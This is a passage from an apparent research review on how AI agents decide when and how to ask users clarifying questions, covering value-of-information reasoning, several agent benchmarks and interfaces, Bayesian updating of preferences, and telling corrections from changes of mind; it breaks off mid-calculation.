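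The method worked less well when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the combined animal and medical task, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best-tuned alternative. At 0.10, it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a tuned confidence threshold. At 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, which scored 0, but the method still asked questions and scored −0.96. On the shopping task, GPT-4.1 also did slightly better by never asking when the penalty was 0.05 per question. The model probably overestimated how much it would learn from the answers. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

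The method also looks only one question ahead, so it would miss questions that are useful only in combination, as in Boutilier's example of the ring of items. Dong and colleagues call it parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to set a penalty for asking a question, on the same scale as the value of a correct diagnosis. They use the same penalty for every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification, and the interruption experiments suggest it is a large one.

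### Asking too much and asking too little

Most agents run without any such calculation. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what they do when information is missing, by removing some of it from tasks that agents could already do at least in part. The resulting 285 incomplete tasks came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents use software tools; TheAgentCompany, where they do office work in a simulated firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair code. Agents attempted each task three times, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions, and a task counted as a success if at least one attempt succeeded.

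| | MCP-Atlas: attempts with a question | MCP-Atlas: success without and with the tool | SWE-Bench Pro: attempts with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: success without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues used another language model as a judge, and it flagged needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's readiness to ask helped. Some of those tasks were chosen because agents had consistently failed them without the missing information. On these, GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71% with the tool for asking questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely used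 it, went from 45% to 48%.

The number of questions an agent asks also depends on what it is told about the user. Over 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt said that the user was sitting and waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Average progress rose by 25.6 points with the patient user and 16.7 points with the executive. Whether the additional 8.9 points justify 142 more questions depends on whose time they take.

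Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, set a harder test, with three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. One request, for instance, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. A simulated human answers only questions that concern one of the gaps. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that do so, and recall is the share of gaps that it resolves. The score combines them:

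Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, and it scores only 14.5%.

On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time with full information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. It resolved 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5% and resolved only 14% of the gaps. The best result on coding tasks with the asking tool was 9% (12% in the paper's running text). Some of these failures came after the agent had noticed a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

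Success drops so steeply partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass, so it can ask quite well and still fail most of these tasks. If it finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.61, and finding one doesn't affect the others, it finds all four on about 14% of attempts. At least one of three attempts then succeeds about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

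Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps found. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a one in four chance of being useful. The trained model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it hadn't seen in training. Training on either database or coding tasks also helped with the other. A deployed agent would need a different penalty for each user, since one in four may be far too low a bar for the busy executive.

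### How quickly an answer loses its value

In the trip example, a single purchase cut the value of an answer from 3.2 to 1.2. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tried to measure this decline for language-model agents in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a preprint from May 2026. Following Pu and colleagues, they divide missing information into four types: the goal (what to produce), inputs (where to find the data), constraints (rules and limits) and context.

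The preprint begins with a bound. For a missing type of information *d*, let the commitment C_d(t) be the fraction of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on *d*. Then:

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

Some committed actions can be undone at a price, although the argument for the bound assumes they can't. If the agent has only bought the train ticket, its commitment is 1 and the bound implies that an answer is worth nothing, when it is actually worth 1.2. Commitment can also fall, because it is a fraction of the actions taken so far. If the agent then reads ten pages of hotel reviews, its commitment drops to 1/11, though the ticket is no easier to change. The bound is therefore more useful as a rough prediction that information about the goal, which affects almost every step, should lose its value quickly, and information about inputs more slowly.

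To test this, Gulati and colleagues used 84 incomplete task variants from LHAW. They first measured how many actions each model took on each task with complete instructions. They then ran the incomplete version and supplied the missing information in a message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. The agents couldn't ask questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only, for a total of 6,048 runs.

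The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one model working on one task variant.

| Missing information (cases) | Complete from start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | |
| Goal (18) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input (28) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
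| Constraint (23) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Context (5) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | |
| Goal (65) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input (50) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Constraint (15) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | |
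| Goal (21) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input (24) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint (31) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Context (12) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The clearest result is for goals on MCP-Atlas. Agents that learned the goal at 10% of the run did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, while agents that learned it at 70% did no better than those that never learned it. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a spreadsheet-friendly format, but the agents assumed JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, every model had already finished in the wrong format.

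Gulati and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that supplying any type of information after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never supplying it. Their own results contradict this. Of the 22 figures in the 70% and 90% columns, 12 are higher than the figure for never supplying the information, four are equal and six are lower, three of them by just 0.01. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents given late information scored higher in every case. Agents that learned the goal at 90% of the run succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. These results may make late information look somewhat better than it is, because some of these tasks take only one action, so all five messages arrive at the same moment. But that doesn't make the claim in the abstract correct. The abstract also presents the findings as evidence against the idea that earlier is always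 better, although they write in the results section, "Earlier is always better."

Most of the cells are small. The main result for goals on MCP-Atlas is a fall from 14 successes in 18 cases to 7, and those cases include the same tasks repeated with different models. Only five MCP-Atlas cases lacked context. On TheAgentCompany, agents with complete instructions failed at least 70% of the time, so better timing had little room to help. It also had little room to help with constraints on MCP-Atlas, where complete instructions did no better than incomplete ones. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found that supplying information helped significantly only when it concerned goals or constraints, agents consistently failed the task without it, and it arrived no later than 30% of the way through the run.

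They also argue that the timing effects depend on the task rather than the model, because the models' results correlate strongly across tasks. That correlation could also mean that the same tasks are hard for every model. The figures for wasted work are more consistent. The later the information arrived, the larger the share of the agent's earlier actions that had no counterpart in a run with complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from 0% to 22%. The share is an upper limit on the waste, since the agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

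In a second experiment, three of the models chose when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task lacked something, and the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the agent to ask for it, so GPT-5.2's rate looks more like under-asking than the over-asking Gulati and colleagues describe. Their conclusion that the models asked too late about goals is plausible, but these sessions can't show that the timing did any harm, because learning the goal didn't measurably help at any point in the run on this benchmark.

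The study gives moderate support for settling the goal early but little for any particular percentage. A percentage is probably the wrong measure, because the trip agent can compare fares for an hour without reducing the value of the user's answer, then lose most of that value with one click on "buy".

### When the user will know more later

The PwC experiment could hardly have found a benefit from waiting, because the inserted information was just as accurate at 10% of the run as at 90%. Real answers can improve with time. An agent should ask at the time *t* when

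VOI(t) − c(t) − d(t)

is highest, where d(t) is the loss from having waited until then, for example through higher fares. VOI(t) falls as the agent commits itself, but it can rise as the user or the agent learns more.

Suppose the user will find out tonight whether she has an early meeting in Vienna. If the agent asks her today, she has to guess, and there is a 25% chance that her answer is wrong, whichever type she is. Today's answer is worth 1.5, while tomorrow's is worth the full 3.2. After subtracting 1 for the question, the agent gains 0.5 by asking today and 2.2 by asking tomorrow. It should wait unless the delay would reduce tomorrow's gain by more than 1.7.

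Waiting also helps if the user will learn from the options. A traveller who hasn't seen any fares may not know what a fast journey costs. If the agent asks how much saving two hours is worth to her, she may give a number that means little, and the agent will then plan around it. It is better to search first and ask once she has seen a few real trips. This matters even more if people construct their preferences, because an early question may prompt her to settle on an arbitrary figure.

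Sometimes the agent needs to learn more before asking. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 descriptions of database tasks but no access to the databases, and let it ask any questions. It resolved only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. It was best at spotting contradictions, which were often visible in the instructions. Most of the missing details became apparent only after it had looked at the data. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many important ones.

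Exploring this way is safe as long as the agent doesn't commit to anything in the meantime. Sometimes it can book before asking. If the railway lets customers cancel for free until tomorrow evening, the agent can buy the train ticket today and ask once the user has heard about her meeting. Cancelling the ticket then costs nothing, so her answer is still worth 3.2 if the flight is still available at the same price.

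## Designing the dialogue: questions from the system and changes from the user

Once the agent has decided when to ask, it has to choose a question. The form of the question affects how much work the user has to do and what the agent learns from her answer. She also needs a way to give input without being asked, because the agent won't always notice that there is something to ask.

### Forms of question

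| Form | Example | What the user has to do | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight | "How many euros is an hour worth to you?" | Produce a number | An exact weight, if she has one |
| Bound | "Would you pay €80 to arrive eight hours earlier?" | Say yes or no | An upper or lower limit on a weight |
| Pairwise choice | "This train or this flight?" | Compare two whole trips | Something about several weights at once |
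| Open question | "What else matters on this trip?" | Recall a wish and phrase it | Features that its model may lack |
| Critique | "Like this, but cheaper" | React to a proposal | Which feature to improve, but rarely by how much |
| Question after experience | "Would you take the night train again?" | Judge something she has just tried | A preference that rests less on guesswork |

Direct questions are, in theory, the most informative. The classic version is the standard gamble, in which the user states the exact probability that would make a gamble between the best and worst outcomes as good as a given outcome for certain. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, consider such questions practically impossible to answer with confidence. Benabbou and Perny use bound questions, as do Regan and Boutilier. These are easier because the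 user only has to say whether a value is above or below a given threshold, but they get harder as the range of possible values narrows. A traveller may be sure that an hour is worth more than €5 to her and have no idea whether it is worth more than €19.

A choice between two whole trips is closer to the decision the user faces, but her answer reflects several features at once. If she picks the flight, she may value speed, or she may hate sleeping on trains.

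None of these forms can bring up a feature that is missing from the agent's model. An open question can, but only if the user thinks to mention the feature. Asking the user to critique a proposal may work better, because seeing the proposal can remind them of it.

The preference-reversal experiments are a reason to match the question to the decision. An agent that will pick a trip for the user should probably ask her about trips.

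### How one answer changes the belief

To learn from a pairwise choice, the agent needs an estimate of how often people choose the option that is worse for them. The standard assumption is that they do so often when two options are nearly equal and rarely when one is much better. Let U_w(A) be the value of option A to a user with weights *w*. The probability that she chooses A over B is then

P(A over B | w) = exp(β U_w(A)) / [exp(β U_w(A)) + exp(β U_w(B))]

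The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the better option. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, use this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, with β fixed at 1. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

new P(w) ∝ P(answer | w) × old P(w)

Suppose the night train costs €60 and takes 12 hours, and the flight costs €140 and takes four. The flight saves eight hours for an extra €80. The agent assigns equal probability to an hour being worth €5, €10 or €20 to the user, and sets β at 0.05 per euro. The user chooses the flight.

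| Value of an hour | Flight's advantage to her | Chance that she picks the flight | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | −€40 | 12% | 33% | 7% |
| €10 | €0 | 50% | 33% | 31% |
| €20 | €80 | 98% | 33% | 61% |

The agent now leans strongly towards €20, but it hasn't ruled out €5, so her later choices can still swing the belief back.

Wang and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the user's separate answers, which relies on the strong assumption that her errors are independent. If every question shows the travel time in large type and the price in small type, she may overrate speed each time, and the agent will grow more and more confident in the wrong weight.

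When there are many criteria, the updated belief has no exact formula, so Wang and colleagues approximate it in under a second. This speed lets their program search whole sequences of questions before picking the next one, so it can find questions that are useful only in combination.

### One cycle of example-critiquing

The ISY-travel tool uses example-critiquing, in which the user reacts to proposed options and the system revises them. If the system shows only the options that best fit the preferences she has stated so far, she may never see anything that reminds her of those she left out. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, therefore add suggestions computed from the user's current preference model and the preferences she may hold but hasn't stated.

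Take a traveller who has asked only for a cheap trip:

| Option | Price | Hours | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | €40 | 15 | 0 |
| Coach and train | €55 | 16 | 1 |
| Night train | €60 | 12 | 0 |
| Day train | €75 | 9 | 2 |
| Flight | €140 | 4 | 0 |

The three cheapest options are the coach, the coach and train, and the night train. But the combined trip is a waste of space on the screen. It is dearer and slower than the coach and has an extra change, so no wish about travel time or changes could make it her best option. The flight ranks last on price and would still come first if she turned out to care a lot about time. It makes a better suggestion, and one cycle might go as follows:

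1. The system shows the coach and the night train as the best matches, and the flight as a suggestion.
2. The user sees how short the flight is and asks for something faster than the night train that costs less than the flight.
3. The system keeps her preference for low prices and adds one for short journeys, with a provisional value of €9 an hour.
4. It ranks the options again. The day train now comes first, at €156 for money and time together, against €168 for the night train.
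5. It shows the night train beside it as the new suggestion, because the night train would win if she would pay more than €12 to avoid two changes.

Viappiani and colleagues tested their suggestions with simulated and real users. They report that the suggestions prompted people to state more preferences and improved the chance of finding the best item by up to 78%. A suggestion can also give the user a preference she didn't have before.

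### Asking after the user has tried something

Most questions about preferences require people to imagine an outcome, and people can be wrong about what they will like. Hui and Boutilier tried letting people experience the outcomes before answering. They tested a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests ways to highlight a phrase, varying its length and the quality of its suggestions. In the conceptual version, 13 people saw descriptions and screenshots and said whether they would prefer one fixed toolbar or a system that showed the best toolbar with a stated probability and the worst otherwise. In the experiential version, eight people completed ten highlighting tasks with each alternative and then answered the same question. For a probability of 0.7, they used the best toolbar in seven tasks and the worst in three.

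They conclude that hands-on questions helped people understand the gambles and gave a more accurate picture of the trade-offs. The claim about accuracy assumes that judgements after use are closer to a person's real preferences, which is plausible, but a comparison of two small groups can't establish it. The hands-on questions also took a lot of time, since each answer required 20 tasks. A shorter hybrid procedure gave similar results in much less time.

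In a task with many steps, the user has some of these experiences anyway. If the agent has booked her on the night train to Vienna, it can wait until after the trip to ask how she wants to travel home. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) models this idea as an MDP with an unknown reward, where the burden of a question and the noise in the answer both depend on the user's recent states. In the noisy-choice formula, this would make β larger for options she has just tried. Doubling β in the example above would cut the probability of €5 an hour from 7% to 1% after the same answer.

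Their application is a home thermostat that responds to changing electricity prices. It asks how much the user would have to save to accept one degree more for one hour in the current conditions. She can already feel the current temperature, so she only has to imagine the alternative. In simulations that combined real and synthetic data, the system earned more reward than several simpler strategies, after subtracting the burden of its questions.

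In this model, the agent may also have reason to move to a state only because the user can answer a question there. For example, a thermostat might let the house warm by one degree for an hour to find out whether the user minds. That seems harmless, but few travellers would want an agent to book a bad hotel to learn how much they dislike it.

### Questions in the middle of household tasks

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for agents that discover preferences while they work. The agent gets a request such as "Prepare omelet for breakfast" in a simulated home that it explores through text commands. At any step, it can open cupboards, crack eggs or ask the user an open-ended question. A language model plays the user, with one of 16 personas. Each persona has about 14 preferences, of which five or six apply to a typical task. For example, one user wants non-dairy milk,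 and another wants the cereal poured before the milk.

Language models tend to assume such things rather than ask, so Patel and colleagues also developed a training method, Reflection-DPO:

1. The agent attempts a task without knowing the user's preferences.
2. At each step, a "teacher" model that does know them proposes an action of its own.
3. Where the two differ, the agent writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action.
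4. If adding the question makes the agent sufficiently more likely to predict that action, training rewards the question. Otherwise it usually rewards the teacher's action.

These are the results for personas that the agent had not met in training, all with the model Llama 3.1 70B:

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| No extra training | 34.3% | 2.3 |
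| Reasons in writing before each action | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Knows every preference from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

The trained agent also asked better questions. It began with broad ones, such as whether the user wanted toppings on her cereal, and switched to yes-or-no questions when few options remained. The agent that asked before every action wasted many of its questions on facts it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

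Still, the trained agent asked about seven more questions per task than the untrained one and satisfied 8.6 percentage points more preferences. With five or six preferences per task, that is about one additional preference for every two breakfasts. Few people would answer that many extra questions for so small a gain. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not penalize questions. The last row of the table suggests that better questions can solve only part of the problem. An agent that knew everything about the user still failed on a third of her preferences, in some cases because it toasted the bread but forgot the butter.

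### Interviews, and the danger of too much detail

An agent can also ask more of its questions before the work begins, when changes are easy to make. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* with 400 people who each designed a personal feed for the social network BlueSky. Everyone first wrote a description of the posts they wanted. Half then answered questions from a language model about the purpose of the feed, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half got written advice to consider the same points and described their feed again. The system built a feed from each description, and participants compared their two unlabeled feeds.

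In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred their first one and 23% had no preference. In the group with written advice, 33% preferred the new feed, 28% preferred their first one and 37% had no preference, so the advice hardly improved the feed. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and 50% in the corresponding first feeds. The interview seems to have worked by asking about specific gaps in what participants had said. One participant had asked for scores, highlights and trade rumours, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues they meant, and the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

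Some people who preferred their first feed complained that the interview had made the new one repetitive or less relevant. One person wanted posts about Star Wars and got fewer of them after the interview, because the collection had a limited number of these posts and the extra requirements reduced the weight given to the one that mattered. People also answer questions about things they don't feel strongly about, so a system that treats every answer as a requirement will end up fitting noise.

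Popowski and colleagues draw several lessons for other systems. Participants often adopted or even pasted in the interviewer's examples, so designers should present suggestions as provisional and let users revise them before the system does anything resource-intensive. The system should also warn users when their wishes are hard to satisfy together. For example, there may be no direct train under €50 that arrives before nine. Telling the traveller which wish rules out the most options would help her more than offering a poor match with no explanation.

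They also recommend letting users mark a preference as tentative, low-priority or "not sure". A low-priority preference calls for a small weight, as when someone is quite certain that she slightly prefers a window seat. A tentative or "not sure" preference calls for a small β, as when someone suspects that speed matters a great deal to her. If the traveller who picked the flight had added that she wasn't sure, the agent could have cut β to a quarter of its value. Her answer would then have moved the three probabilities from 33% each to 23%, 31% and 45%, instead of 7%, 31% and 61%. In the feed interview, people rated each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential, which records importance but not confidence.

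### What the user has to see

Users can't object to a choice if they don't know that the agent made one. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with blind and low-vision people, who can't easily glance at the screen to see what an agent is doing. Four participants used a browser agent for a week and gave it 576 requests that the websites could fulfil. Of these, 19% lacked necessary details and another 13% had several equally good answers, such as two hotels at the same lowest price. The agent usually picked one and continued. When a participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, it chose one of several equally priced bottles without mentioning that their flavours and ratings differed.

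Morae, the agent they built in response, checks for such choices at every step. Its language model generates clarifying questions and tries to answer them from the request, the current page and its past actions. Morae continues if it finds the answer, but if the answer depends on the user's preferences, it pauses and builds a small form that works with a screen reader and lists the relevant differences. On 256 tasks across eight types of interface, Morae was better at detecting when to pause and completed more tasks than OpenAI's Operator and other agents. In a user study, 10 blind or low-vision participants also chose options that suited them better with Morae. Sighted users who leave an agent running in the background are probably in much the same position as the participants in the field study.

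Before the trip agent buys anything, its user should be able to see at least that it assumes she wants the cheapest trip, that it will book the night train and then a hotel near the station, and that the ticket is expensive to change. *Interactive Preferences and Decision-Theoretic Planning*, by Williams, Bailey and colleagues, describes an early pair of tools that show much of this kind of information to students planning their courses. The student starts from a ready-made profile, such as "Wants to go to grad school" or "Wants to party like a rock star", and adjusts it on a scale from "must not have" to "must have". The planner then solves an MDP and displays the recommended action. It draws each possible result as a rectangle, which is larger if the result is more probable and bluer if the result is better. Each plan stays open in its own tab with the preferences that produced it, so the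 student can compare plans and return to an earlier one.

In their example, a student called Petra wants to take a course on artificial intelligence (AI) and dreads one on programming languages, where she would have to speak in every class. The plan includes the AI course. When she and her adviser review the plan, they notice that she will probably get a poor grade in AI because she did badly in related subjects. Petra raises her rating for programming languages, lowers her rating for AI and gets a new plan.

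Williams and colleagues present this as a user refining her preferences, but that description may not fit, because Petra has learned about her chances, not about how much she enjoys either subject. If good grades matter more to her than the planner assumed, she should have raised the weight on grades. Instead she adjusted the ratings of two courses until the right plan came out. That works this time, but the system now has a record that she likes programming languages, which it will use the next time she plans a semester. An interface can avoid this by letting users change a step in the plan without changing their recorded preferences.

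### Plans that users can edit and interrupt

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets users edit its plan before and during execution (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). A lead agent writes the plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language, and other agents browse the web, write code and handle files. The user can rewrite the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing starts until she accepts the plan. While the plan runs, she can pause it, change the remaining steps, or take over the browser and hand it back. If the lead agent decides to change the plan, it must get her approval again.

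A separate check covers steps that the user might not be able to undo. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask for approval.

Mozannar and colleagues estimated the value of having a user available with 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. Language models played the user:

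| Setup | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – |
| User with a more capable model than the agents | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with a human-written plan for solving the task | 51.9% | 10% |

Real users might benefit less than the simulated ones did, although the Magentic-UI paper presents these gains as a lower bound because real users can step in at any time and not only when the system asks. The informed simulated user had a written solution, which real users rarely have. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever Magentic-UI produced none, which happened in 18% of tasks with the informed user. Those answers could account for most of the 21.6-point gain. GAIA questions also have one correct answer whoever is asking, so the test measures the value of knowledgeable help, not how well the system handles a change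 in what the user wants.

A smaller study of Magentic-UI, with 12 people, comes closer to that. Each participant ran three tasks at once for about an hour, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium passes. Seven edited plans before the start to add personal preferences. Ten changed a plan during a run, with mixed results. One said that the system seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, which Magentic-UI didn't allow.

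### Ways of stating a change

A user who wants a different plan can describe the change or make it herself. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, compared several ways of doing so in a prototype called AMBIPOM. It draws the plan as a graph, in which each box is a subtask and each arrow shows which results it needs. Users can do the following:

- write a comment, after which a language model rewrites the whole plan;
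- select part of the plan and have the model rewrite only that part;
- add, delete or edit boxes and arrows by hand;
- have the model merge several boxes or split one.

In a study by He and colleagues, thirteen people from an industrial research lab each repaired eight faulty plans, four with the full system and four with a version that offered only whole-plan comments and simple manual edits. The researchers expected better plans from the full system, but participants did slightly better with the basic one. However, the full system's assisted merging and splitting took less mental effort than manual editing, and commenting on a selected part of the plan reduced the number of messages. Participants generally mixed methods, commenting on the whole plan and then fixing the details by hand. They saw whole-plan comments as easy but risky, and one compared them to rolling dice.

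The larger part of the study used 1,150 plans that the researchers had broken on purpose, along with instructions for repairing them. For the arithmetic problems, they also ran the repaired plans and checked the final answers:

| Repair | Model rewrites whole plan | Model rewrites selected part | Same, but model sees whole plan | Model lists individual edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
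| Assign a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| Add a step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |

Rewriting only the selected part left everything else unchanged, which is what a cautious user would want. It worked well when the change really was local, but mostly failed when the change affected how the steps fit together. Showing the model the rest of the plan helped only somewhat. The comparison isn't quite even, because the instructions for whole-plan rewriting named the steps by number, while those for selected parts used phrases that referred to the selection. The figures for individual edits also make that method look better than it was, because they exclude the 21% of cases in which the model listed an edit the system couldn't carry out.

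Rewriting the whole plan was less dangerous than the participants thought. Depending on the type of repair, it left between 97% and 100% of the unrelated steps unchanged. But even a small unwanted change can be expensive if it affects a purchase, and the user may not notice it.

Of the 178 comments that participants wrote, 169 were instructions to the system and nine described what was wrong. People repairing a faulty plan have good reason to give instructions, so instructions may be less common in other tasks. Even so, an agent will often receive a message like "Take the flight instead", which changes one step and gives no reason.

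### Confirming how far a change reaches

If the trip agent swaps the train for a flight, the hotel near the station may no longer make sense. The agent can keep the hotel or reconsider the whole trip, including parts the user was happy with. The safest course is to tell her, before acting, what will change, what will stay and what the change will cost: "I'll change your ticket to the flight, for a fee. You'd still be staying by the station. Shall I look for a hotel closer to your meeting?" The agent should also not assume that she wants to fly on every future trip.

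However, users soon tire of confirming changes. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study disliked having to approve a new plan right after requesting the change themselves, and six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. They did want to approve payments and emails. Four asked for a third option besides approving and rejecting, so that they could say what to do instead. A reasonable rule is for the system to make a change without asking if it affects only what the user mentioned and is easy to reverse, and to ask first otherwise.

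Whichever rule the agent follows, it should point out what changed from the old plan rather than display the whole new one. AMBIPOM posts a short note after each revision that lists the steps it added or removed, and three participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see. Users don't reliably find the changes on their own. In the AMBIPOM study, participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired they began to accept anything that looked plausible.

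## Telling a correction from a change of mind

A user who asked the trip agent to keep things cheap now writes, "Get me there sooner." The agent could buy the faster ticket, but it still has to arrange a hotel and a journey home, and how it should do that depends on why she wrote the message.

### One message, four explanations

As with the earlier message about the flight, she may be correcting a wrong answer on the form, reporting a real change of mind (preference drift), or giving new information, such as a nine o'clock meeting. She could also have written the message by mistake, perhaps while thinking of a different trip.

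To see how much depends on the explanation, suppose users send one of two messages. Type P users write "keep it cheap" 90% of the time and "get me there sooner" 10% of the time. Type T users write the first 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The agent starts with a 40% probability that the user is type T, and her first message, "keep it cheap", lowers it to 13%. Then she writes "get me there sooner".

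| Why she wrote it | What the agent should do | Probability of type T afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Add the meeting to the task and leave her weights alone | 13% |
| Correction | Delete the first message as evidence and keep the second | 84% |
| Slip | Delete the second message and keep the first | 13% |
| Preference drift | Treat the first message as true when she wrote it, and rely more on the second now | 75%, if there was a 20% chance that she changed type in between |

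Neither new information nor a slip changes the agent's belief about the user's weights, and only new information should change the ticket. A correction and a drift both make type T likely, but after a correction, the agent should also doubt anything else it concluded from the first message, such as that she wants a cheap hotel. If her preferences drifted instead, those conclusions were right at the time and may be right again next month.

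An agent that cannot tell these cases apart would usually treat both messages as noisy evidence about one fixed type. It would then assign type T a probability of 54%, which fits none of the four explanations.

### How far a revision reaches

The agent also has to work out the scope of the revision. The user may want only a faster ticket to Vienna, or she may want the rest of this trip, including the journey home, to be faster too. She may even want all her future trips to be faster.

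*Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives an example of a very narrow change. Someone cycling to meet a friend gets a flat tyre, and fixing the bicycle becomes the immediate goal. The cyclist still wants to meet the friend, so an assistant should drop the repair goal as soon as the tyre is fixed.

If the agent applies a revision too narrowly, the user has to repeat herself. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes this limitation in shared control, where a person can temporarily redirect a robot's motion but the robot learns nothing from it. If the agent applies a revision too broadly, she has to undo changes she never asked for, and she may not notice them until the next trip. A sensible compromise is to keep one set of weights for the current trip and another for the user's general preferences. Her message can change the trip weights a lot and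 the general ones only slightly, until she makes the same choice on several trips.

### Allowing for a change of type

Suppose that, after a longer conversation, the agent is 99% sure that the user is type P. She then writes "get me there sooner", which type T says with probability 0.8 and type P with probability 0.1. If the agent assumes that her type never changes, Bayes' rule gives

P(T) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.07

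At 7%, the agent still buys the night train. She would have to send the same message three times in a row before it bought the flight.

Now suppose the agent allows a 20% chance that she has switched type, in either direction, since her last message. Before it reads the new message, it adds the chance that she was already type T and stayed that way to the chance that she was type P and switched:

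0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.206

Then it applies Bayes' rule as before:

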